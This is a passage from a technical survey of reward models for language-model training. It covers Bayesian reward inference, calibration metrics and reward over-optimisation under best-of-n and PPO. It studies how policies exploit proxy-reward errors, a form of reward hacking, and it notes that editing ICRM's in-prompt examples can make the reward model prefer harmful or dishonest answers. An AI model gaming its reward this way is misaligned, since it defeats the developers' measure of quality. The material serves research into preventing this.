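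Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) later got less favourable results for AVRIL in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they compared it with 5,000 samples from the true posterior in each of 100 random grid worlds. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The results were also very sensitive to c. When c was too small, the distributions reverted to the prior, and when it was too large, they collapsed almost to single values.

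The objective helps to explain this sensitivity. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Q-values imply a reward of 0 for some action, the last two terms are largest when the variance of q is 1 − c. At c = 0.1, q keeps 90% of the prior variance, and at c = 1 it shrinks to a point. If the same step appears a thousand times in the data, every term in the sum grows a thousandfold and the best variance does not change, whereas a true posterior would become narrower.

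Bajgar and colleagues give another reason for the overconfidence. AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, so its rewards have to agree with a single policy, even though many policies could have produced the demonstrations. Their method, QVIRL, learns a joint distribution over the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time. They tested it on problems as large as Atari games, but not on language models. QVIRL handles the possible next actions one at a time, which is easy with the few actions of a joystick but much harder with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

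#### Demonstrations and preferences

AVA has two versions. AVA-d learns from demonstrations with the objective above. AVA-p learns from preference pairs. It also lowers the probability of the tokens in rejected responses and adds a term, σ(reward gap), that favours a higher reward for the preferred response. The gap uses only the reward at the last token, so the rewards of earlier tokens do not enter it directly.

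The extra term also omits the logarithm used in the Bradley-Terry loss. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by 3 points, the term's gradient with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of only 0.045, compared with 0.95 for the Bradley-Terry loss. Mislabelled pairs therefore do less harm, but the model also learns less from its own worst mistakes.

Cai and colleagues trained reward models from GPT-2 and BART, each with fewer than 150 million parameters. For AVA-d, they used only the preferred responses. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly. Preference Transformer, an earlier method, also gives rewards to intermediate steps, but as single scores rather than distributions.

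| Method | Harmless, GPT-2 | Harmless, BART | Helpful, GPT-2 | Helpful, BART | Summaries, GPT-2 | Summaries, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.02 | 68.96 | 69.39 | 67.56 | 59.27 | 59.27 |
| Preference Transformer | 70.26 | 71.32 | 71.37 | 72.37 | 59.31 | 56.91 |
| AVA-p | 70.27 | 72.30 | 72.37 | 74.84 | 61.79 | 64.31 |
| AVA-d | 70.54 | 70.36 | 69.75 | 69.15 | 62.06 | 59.00 |

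AVA-p beat both baselines in every column, although by only 0.01 points in one. AVA-d's results are surprisingly good for a method trained without rejected responses, but there is reason to doubt them. Five of its six accuracies match, to two decimal places, those of a version of AVA-p without the term that makes rejected responses less likely. That version still learns from the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, so its results should not be this close to AVA-d's. The table may contain the same results twice by mistake.

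The researchers used the GPT-2 reward models to train Llama 2 7B with PPO and compared the resulting responses. The reward models' gains in accuracy barely affected the trained policies.

| Task | AVA-p wins | Tie | Bradley-Terry wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 9.2% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| Helpfulness | 1.8% | 97.2% | 1.0% |
| Summaries | 18.5% | 66.3% | 15.2% |

A policy trained directly with AVA-p performed about as well as DPO on harmlessness, with 13.7% wins, 73.8% ties and 12.5% losses. The comparisons included no significance tests, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. AVA-d had a clearer lead over SFT on general instructions, where it won 58.1% of comparisons and lost 34.7%.

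These experiments do not test whether the uncertainty is useful, because PPO uses only the mean of each token's reward distribution as the reward, not the standard deviation.

### A posterior over the preference probability

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses the Beta distribution from the start of this section. Its model, ICRM, reads a few example preference pairs in its prompt and scores new responses by the standard that the examples suggest. Developers can change the standard by changing the examples, without further training.

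For each response the model outputs a utility, u, and a confidence, s. From the scores of two responses it computes a Beta distribution over z, the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l. The distribution has mean μ and concentration τ:

μ = σ(u_w − u_l)

τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1

where softplus(s) = log(1 + e^s) keeps the contributions positive. The mean is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. The variance is μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1), so a high concentration means a narrow distribution.

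#### The loss and its optimum

In the loss, q is this distribution, Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ):

L = −E_q[log z] + κ · KL(q ‖ Beta(1, 1))

The first term favours a high probability for the labelled preference. The second penalises departures from the uniform prior, with a weight κ that is either fixed or inversely proportional to the number of examples in the prompt. Both terms have exact formulas, so training does not require sampling z.

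To find the optimum, we can take κ out as a factor and combine the two terms. Up to a constant, the loss is then κ times the KL divergence from q to a distribution proportional to z^(1/κ), which is Beta(1 + 1/κ, 1). The loss is lowest when q equals that distribution, so

μ = (1 + 1/κ)/(2 + 1/κ) and τ = 2 + 1/κ

At κ = 1, the best preference probability is 2/3 and the distribution is Beta(2, 1), the exact posterior after one vote. At κ = 0.1, the probability is 11/12 and the distribution is Beta(11, 1), as if ten annotators had all made the same choice. The best gap in utility is ln(1 + 1/κ), which is 0.69 at κ = 1 and 2.40 at κ = 0.1.

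More examples in the prompt also raise this target. If κ is 0.1 divided by the number of examples, then with 16 examples the single label counts as 160 votes and the optimal probability is 99.4%. The formula gives the same target even if the examples contradict one another or are unrelated to the pair.

More labels for the pair itself do not have this effect, because each label adds its own penalty. If three of four annotators prefer A and κ = 0.1, the best mean is 71% and the best concentration is 12. Both numbers are the same if 3,000 of 4,000 labels favor A. If the share of labels for A stays the same, adding labels therefore neither shrinks the correction to the mean nor raises the concentration.

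#### What the optimum prevents

Hong and colleagues present this result as a guarantee against over-optimisation, by which they mean preference probabilities that approach 1 on the training data. This problem is closer to overfitting. The theorem rules out such extreme probabilities at the optimum, as label smoothing does.

It does not prevent over-optimisation in the usual sense. The theorem limits the gap between two responses in a training pair, and assumes each pair's outputs can take any value. A policy can produce responses unlike any in those pairs, such as the 2,000-word ones in the earlier example. Hong and colleagues did not test a policy against a separate gold reward, so their experiments do not show whether the method reduces this problem in practice.

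#### Following the examples

The main experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with up to 16 example pairs per prompt. On RM-Bench, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5 with one example to 67.6 with 8 and 70.8 with 64. A standard Skywork reward model scored 70.2 without examples, and adding 64 examples lowered its score to 67.8. ICRM therefore learned to use the examples, but it needed 64 labelled pairs from the same domain to match the standard model's accuracy without examples.

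The model also followed examples with reversed labels, choosing the more harmful or dishonest answer in up to 89% of test pairs. Anyone who can edit the examples can therefore reverse which answers the reward model prefers.

Hong and colleagues also report an unusual kind of calibration error. They reversed the labels of a fraction of the examples and measured how often the model made the reversed choice on moral dilemmas. The error is the average absolute difference between the fraction of labels reversed and the fraction of reversed choices. It fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64.

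A model with accurate preference probabilities could do badly on this measure. Suppose 30% of the examples are reversed and the model assigns the usual answer a 70% chance of being preferred in every pair. It would then never choose the reversed answer, so its error would be 0.30. The measure shows that the model responds to the mixture of examples, but not that its probabilities match how often people agree.

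The KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement on this measure. In a test on safety data with 32 examples, a Bradley-Terry model trained with examples in its prompt had an error of 0.26. ICRM without the penalty, which uses a Beta distribution instead, had almost the same error, 0.25. A fixed penalty reduced ICRM's error to 0.14, and a penalty that weakened as examples were added reduced it to 0.10.

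#### Using the confidence in reinforcement learning

To train a policy, Hong and colleagues multiply a response's utility by its confidence, softplus(s). With eight pairs of right and wrong mathematics solutions as examples, training on this reward raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 test problems from 37.2% to 53.8%. Training with a standard reward model gave 51.4%, and training with a program that checked the answers gave 50.4%. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Training with another version of ICRM, which had been trained with a stronger penalty, gave 50.2%.

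Multiplying utility by confidence can also change which response ranks first. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and a confidence of 3, while B has a utility of 2 and a confidence of 1. Their rewards are 3 and 2, so A ranks first despite its lower utility. If both utilities were 5 points lower, the training loss would be the same, but the rewards would be −12 and −3, and B would rank first. The ranking depends on an offset that comparisons leave undetermined, so developers would need to set that offset before using confidence in this way.

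## Calibration of preference probabilities

A Bradley-Terry reward model is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring response in 75% of the pairs where the model predicts a 75% chance that they will, and likewise for every other probability.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group pairs into bins by predicted probability, take the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

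ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Here is a made-up example with 100 pairs.

| Predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Pairs | Wins | Observed frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 · 0.05 + 0.3 · 0.10 + 0.3 · 0.15, or 0.095. The model is overconfident in every bin.

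The table puts the response that the model favours first in each pair. Preference datasets instead put the annotator's choice first, and binning pairs in that order is misleading. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts 80% for the response it favours in every pair. The annotator's choice then has a predicted probability of 80% in four-fifths of the pairs and 20% in the rest. Since the first response is always the one chosen, the observed frequency is 100% in both bins, and the ECE is 0.32 instead of zero. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. In the table, this would add a mirror image of each row, such as a 40% prediction with an observed frequency of 45%, and leave the ECE at 0.095.

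### Why a single score is not a probability

Applying the sigmoid to a single reward does not give the probability that the response is good, because each prompt's rewards include an arbitrary offset. A reward of 2 gives σ(2), or 88%, but adding 3 to the offset raises this to 99%. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the sigmoid directly to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting probabilities implied that 90% of answers were correct, but the true rate was 47%.

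Applications that need a probability for a single response, such as deciding whether to block it, therefore require an extra calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* points out. One option is Platt scaling, which predicts the probability σ(a · r + b) after fitting a and b to responses labelled right or wrong. After Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated the Skywork scores with 100 labels, the probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.217, only slightly better than the 0.249 from always predicting 47%. One likely reason is that a single b cannot correct offsets that differ between prompts.

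For pairs, b has to be zero, which leaves only the scale to adjust. With any other value of b, the predicted probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A would not add up to one.

### Rescaling and the KL penalty

Dividing every reward by a temperature T changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking. With T = 2, every reward gap in the example halves, so predictions of 60%, 80% and 95% become 55%, 67% and 81%. The ECE falls from 0.095 to 0.014.

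Rescaling also changes the effective β in later training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the optimal policy as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) acting as the likelihood, so dividing r by T is the same as multiplying β by T. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the original reward model predicts that one will be preferred 95% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy favours that response by 361 to 1 with the original rewards, but by 19 to 1 with T = 2. Dividing β by T as well keeps the policy the same as before calibration.

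Even with calibrated rewards, the policy's choices match the annotators' choices only at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the policy raises the annotators' odds to the twentieth power, so a 55% preference becomes odds of about 55 to 1.

Some training methods use an estimated probability of success as the reward. *SWE-RM* (2025), which scores attempts at software tasks this way, shows that the calibration error at each score multiplies the policy gradient. If attempts scored 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, their reward is 0.3 too high. The same error on every attempt would cancel out, but an uneven error changes which attempts the policy learns to imitate.

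### How RewardUQ compared uncertainty methods

A calibrated probability does not show how much data it is based on, so Bayesian reward models and ensembles also report a standard deviation. *RewardUQ* compared four methods that do this.

| Method | Source of the standard deviation | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 networks on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
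| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of adapter weights | 4 billion |
| Dropout on a DPO policy | 20 random dropout patterns | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation | 32 billion |

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models. They chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and then also trained on Skywork's 77,000 pairs and the 273,000 pairs used for Tülu 3. They always tested on RewardBench.

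#### Rewarding confident correct predictions

Each method assigns a response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define the interval r ± k·u. k was 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. For example, the intervals 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 1 give a confident prediction, but 3 ± 0.5 and 1 ± 2 do not.

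The ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT/(T + 0.2·F) − CF/(F + 0.2·T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model ranks 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and is confident in 400 of these predictions and in 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Its score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37.

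A high score does not by itself show that a model's uncertainty estimates are good, because the researchers chose a weight of 0.2 to reward accuracy as well as well-placed confidence. A second model with the same accuracy as the first but no uncertainty estimates would be confident about every pair and would score 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40. It would beat the first model, even though the first model's confidence carries useful information. With a weight of 0, the first model would score 0.30 and the second would score 0.

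#### Checking the bounds

A separate metric, the expected bound calibration error, measures the calibration of the intervals. In the example of 3 ± 0.5 against 1 ± 1, the reward gap lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the preference probability should lie between 62% and 97%. The metric bins the upper bounds and counts an error only where the observed frequency exceeds the average bound. Lower bounds need no separate metric, because the lower bound for A over B is one minus the upper bound for B over A.

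Very wide intervals would make this error zero, since every frequency lies between 0% and 100%. But they would overlap, making every prediction unconfident and reducing the ranking score to zero, so the two measures are more informative together.

#### Findings

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but on UltraFeedback it fell behind the ensemble of small networks. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork reward model raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. With general Qwen3 models, those two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the language model. Part of the Skywork advantage comes from additional preference data, because these models had learned from millions of pairs before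 the experiment.

ECE was generally below 0.1 for all four methods. The bound error was below 0.01 for the two models that the researchers examined in detail (Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters) and typically below 0.04 across all settings. The main exception was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, where the bound error rose sharply.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. The researchers attribute this to larger models being more overconfident. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but they were also slightly overconfident in predictions further from 50%.

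*RewardUQ* evaluated the uncertainty estimates without training any policy against these rewards, to avoid the complications of reinforcement learning. Its results therefore do not show which method would produce the best policy. RewardBench also measures calibration against a verifiably better response in each pair, so a model that correctly predicts that 75% of annotators would choose that response looks underconfident by 25 points.

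### Calibration on RewardBench 2

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties domain. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, to calculate the probability that each of a prompt's four responses is the best. This probability is the exponential of the response's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all four. For example, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. They put all four predictions for every prompt into ten bins and compared the predictions in each bin with how often its responses were correct.

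The leaderboard's better-calibrated Bradley-Terry models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance vary by degree, which a model's confidence can reflect, whereas one small error makes a mathematical answer wrong.

The correlation also depends on the reward scale each model happened to have when its developers released it. Dividing a model's rewards by 2 could move it far up or down the calibration ranking without changing its accuracy.

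A model can be well calibrated on pairs but poorly calibrated on choices among more responses. In one of Thies and colleagues' examples, three responses are equally good, so all six possible orders are equally likely. A model gives the order A, B, C and its reverse a probability of 1/3 each, and the other four orders 1/12 each. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but gives B a 1/6 chance of coming first when the true chance is 1/3. A model with one score per response cannot make this exact mistake, but its predictions for four responses rely on the additional Plackett-Luce assumption.

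### A perfect fit with the wrong probabilities

A model can also predict comparisons perfectly and still give wrong probabilities for the events being compared. Suppose a robot pushes a cube, which ends up left of a target half the time and right of it the other half. After each push, a judge sees two of the three outcomes "left", "right" and "on target", and picks the one closer to what happened. "On target" beats "left" whenever the cube went right and loses whenever it went left, so each wins half the time. The other two comparisons are also even. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives all three outcomes the same score and correctly predicts 50% for every comparison. But if we turn the scores into outcome probabilities, "on target" gets 33%, although it never happens.

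Shi and colleagues found this effect in their simulated robot pushes. They ran each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew the true probability of each of 12 outcomes. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model first learned these probabilities directly. On new layouts, its estimates of the chance of a hazard, such as dropping the cube or hitting a protected object, were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

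The researchers then continued training with a Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons from a truthful judge. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that did not occur in any of the 80 runs. In one case, the model's probability for such outcomes rose from less than 0.01% to 41.2%. The model predicted a 36.7% chance of a hazard, when the true chance was 20.0%.

More comparisons did not remove the error, because it is part of the loss's optimum. Before training, the researchers calculated that the optimum would put an average of 37.9 points on impossible or unseen outcomes, and models trained on more data ended up close to that optimum. Much as in the Borda count result, the scores reflect how often an outcome wins, and an outcome can win often by being close to what happens. After training on the same comparisons, a model whose loss included the judge's rule put only about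 half a point on the impossible or unseen outcomes.

The practical effect depended on how the robot used the probabilities. When the robot kept the hazard threshold chosen for the original model, the share of pushes it wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%. A new threshold removed the loss, but choosing it required the true outcome frequencies. When Shi and colleagues excluded four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of probability still went to outcomes that did not occur, but the average loss from the old threshold was below one point.

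The experiment used one small model that predicts events, not a reward model, but the same confusion can arise with rewards. If 90% of annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a calibrated reward model predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers the wrong answer. Developers who read that number as the chance that the answer is correct will be badly wrong.

### Better labels

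With one label per pair, developers can check calibration only across groups of pairs. Suppose all annotators prefer the first response in half of a group's pairs and split evenly on the other half. A model that predicts a 75% preference for the first response in every pair has no calibration error across the group, although it is 25 points off on each pair. Several labels per pair can reveal these errors, but precise estimates are expensive because they require many labels. With ten labels, an observed share of 75% still has a standard error of about 14 points.

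*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses these shares to define calibration for an ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is calibrated if the share of its members that score a response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that response. If 75% of annotators prefer A, three of four reward functions should score A higher. The members need not correspond to real groups of annotators, and the shares alone cannot identify such groups.

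The share of annotators who prefer a response can also serve as a soft label in training. It replaces the fixed 0.9 in the label-smoothing loss, so the best-fitting reward gap gives a predicted probability equal to that share.

Soft labels help only if they are matched to the right pairs, and this may not be visible in accuracy. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 100,000 pairs, with soft labels based partly on another model's predictions. In one comparison they replaced the labels within each group of pairs with their average, and in another they shuffled them among the pairs. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the typical reward gap on new pairs was 90% as large with the original soft labels as with hard labels, 83% with averaged labels and 82% with shuffled ones. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in all three cases.

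Averaging the target probabilities shrinks the average reward gap because, above 50%, each additional percentage point requires a larger increase in the gap. Targets of 95% and 65% require gaps of 2.94 and 0.62, which average 1.78, while two targets of 80% require gaps of 1.39 each.

Labels of absolute quality can improve calibration too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports ECE on RewardBench for the model that predicts a distribution over nine grades. It was 26.7% for the untrained base model, 10.6% after training on comparisons, and 5.2% after adding labels for good, normal and bad responses. This ECE measures calibration over the three quality levels, so it is not comparable with the pairwise figures from *RewardUQ*.

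### Proper scoring rules

A model can have a low ECE without giving useful probabilities. If each pair is counted in both orders, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero, because half of the outcomes are wins. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) defines it as a score whose expected value is best only when the model reports the true probability.

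The two common rules date from the early 1950s, according to *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score, written as a loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

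q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from real disagreement and the second from the model's error. For the 100 pairs in the earlier example, the results are:

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.095 | 0.221 | 0.661 |
| All rewards halved | 0.014 | 0.210 | 0.610 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The uninformative model has the best ECE and the worst score on both proper rules.

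The Bradley-Terry loss is a log score, so with unlimited labels it would favour the true preference probabilities. With few labels, it favours the extreme gaps described earlier. The Brier score limits the penalty for a confident mistake, so one mislabelled pair has less influence. For a wrong prediction made with 99.9% confidence, the penalty is almost 1 under the Brier score and 6.9 under the log score. As a training loss, however, the Brier score has the same drawback as AVA-p's extra term, a small gradient (0.09) when the model ranks a pair wrongly by 3 points.

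### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence after training. Developers set aside some labelled pairs, try different values of the temperature T, and keep the one that gives the best log loss or Brier score on those pairs. They need another set of pairs to measure the result fairly. The correction can be large. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3 on two-choice questions about latitude, which turns 95% confidence into 71%.

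*Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which calibrates models that score steps of reasoning, describes isotonic regression, a more flexible alternative to temperature scaling. It maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases, and it assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve. For pairwise predictions, though, temperature scaling has the advantage of keeping a single reward for each response. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, then A scores 2 above C, and dividing all the gaps by T keeps them consistent. If a curve instead turned gaps of 1 into 0.8 and gaps of 2 into 1.0, no set of scores would fit all three pairs, because two gaps of 0.8 add up to 1.6.

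A single temperature T cannot correct errors in opposite directions. If a model is overconfident about mathematics and underconfident about chat, the T that fits both together best may calibrate neither well.

### Responses unlike the dataset

All of these methods calibrate the model on the kinds of responses that people have labelled. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on other kinds of responses, using a small reward model and English summaries of Reddit posts. The model's ECE rose from 14.5% on the original summaries to 20.0% after they translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating only the posts did not make calibration worse.

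They also replaced, inserted or deleted random words in the summaries. With moderate changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent, although the model could no longer distinguish good summaries from bad ones. The probabilities were therefore most misleading for responses that still looked fairly familiar.

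Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the calibration of their company's 26-billion-parameter judge during reinforcement learning. The judge estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct, and they calibrated it once on answers from four other language models. On 25,600 answers from the policy being trained, its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same base model's token probabilities. Its calibration therefore carried over fairly well to a new policy on similar problems.

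The calibration carried over less well to harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 28%, but only 17% were correct. On programming problems, the ECE was 0.142 with the calibration from mathematics and 0.090 after refitting on 100 labelled programming answers. An offline reward model can't be refitted this way during training, because that would require new labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly warns that accuracy can be misleading when the policy's responses differ from those in the benchmark.

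Rescaling would not help the earlier reward model, which gives one point per 100 words. It is already calibrated on held-out pairs, so the best temperature is 1, and the 2,000-word response would still rank first at any other temperature.

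## Over-optimisation of the learned reward

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour responses with high rewards. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimising the reward also selects for the reward model's errors.

### Quality plus error

We can write the learned reward as true quality plus an error. Suppose that quality and error are independent across a policy's responses to a prompt, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 16 responses then has an average reward of 2.5, of which half is quality and half is error. With 256 responses the average reward is 4.0 and the average quality 2.0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for the expected quality of a response with reward r:

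mean quality + (r − mean reward) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The reward overstates the gain, but quality still rises with it. Independent noise of this kind therefore cannot make quality fall.

Quality can fall if the reward model's largest errors are on bad responses. In the same example, suppose one response in a thousand is a long ramble with a quality of −3. The dataset contains nothing like it, and the reward model scores it 8.

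| Responses drawn | Average quality of the selected response, without rambles | With rambles |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

With 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a ramble, and the ramble then almost always wins. But a test on random pairs from the same policy would barely detect the problem, because only about 0.2% of the pairs would include a ramble.

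Reinforcement learning can also make rambles more common. Under the formula for the optimal policy, rambles would make up 52% of responses at β = 1 and 99.4% at β = 0.5.

### The first systematic measurements

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

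The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward, R:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants a and b separately for each method. We would expect the square root from the noise example. The largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is roughly log n, so the gain should be proportional to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend in the curve, which b controls, mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data.

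To find where the best-of-n curve peaks, we can expand the formula to a·d − b·d². Its slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b), or KL = a²/(4b²)

The gain peaks at a²/(4b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, at 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. It returns to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Halving b would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

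For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b·d. The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Training can reach that point more easily than sampling can, because without a penalty the KL divergence from training grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite.

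### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and at a higher value. More data also helped, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but training for four epochs instead of one did not change it. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

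Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary proxy produced a much better policy with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible because a policy trained without a penalty can go well past the point where it performs best unless training is stopped early.

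Developers who can collect new labels, unlike those limited to a fixed dataset, can divide the same total distance d into k rounds and fit a new reward model in each. The reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k from doing so, assuming that a and b stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

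### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

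This peak rose very slowly, in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2%), but √(log M) fitted better for the larger ones. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse throughout. The pattern also held for the two smaller proxies when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

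The formula comes from a simple model in which the quality of every response is an independent normal draw with standard deviation s. Aouad and colleagues proved that no policy can then gain more than

s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. At best, then, the policy finds the best of about 2pM relevant responses, and the maximum of m normal draws grows no faster than √(2 log m). Once K reaches log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as much data therefore justifies at most 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

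The limit levels off but does not fall. In the proof, a policy comes within a constant factor of the limit by using the posterior average of each response's quality as the reward. If the prior is right, the expected quality of the response the policy selects equals that response's reward, so harder selection does not lower expected quality. Most reward models are a single fit to the data rather than a posterior average, and they can overrate a response on very little evidence.

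Aouad and colleagues simulated KL-regularised training by reweighting the 8,192 samples rather than training a policy, so their results leave out responses that only a trained policy would produce often enough to matter.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that true quality rises and then falls as selection gets stronger in standard best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If the curve has a single peak, developers can easily search for the best setting, but only if they can measure true quality.

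### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

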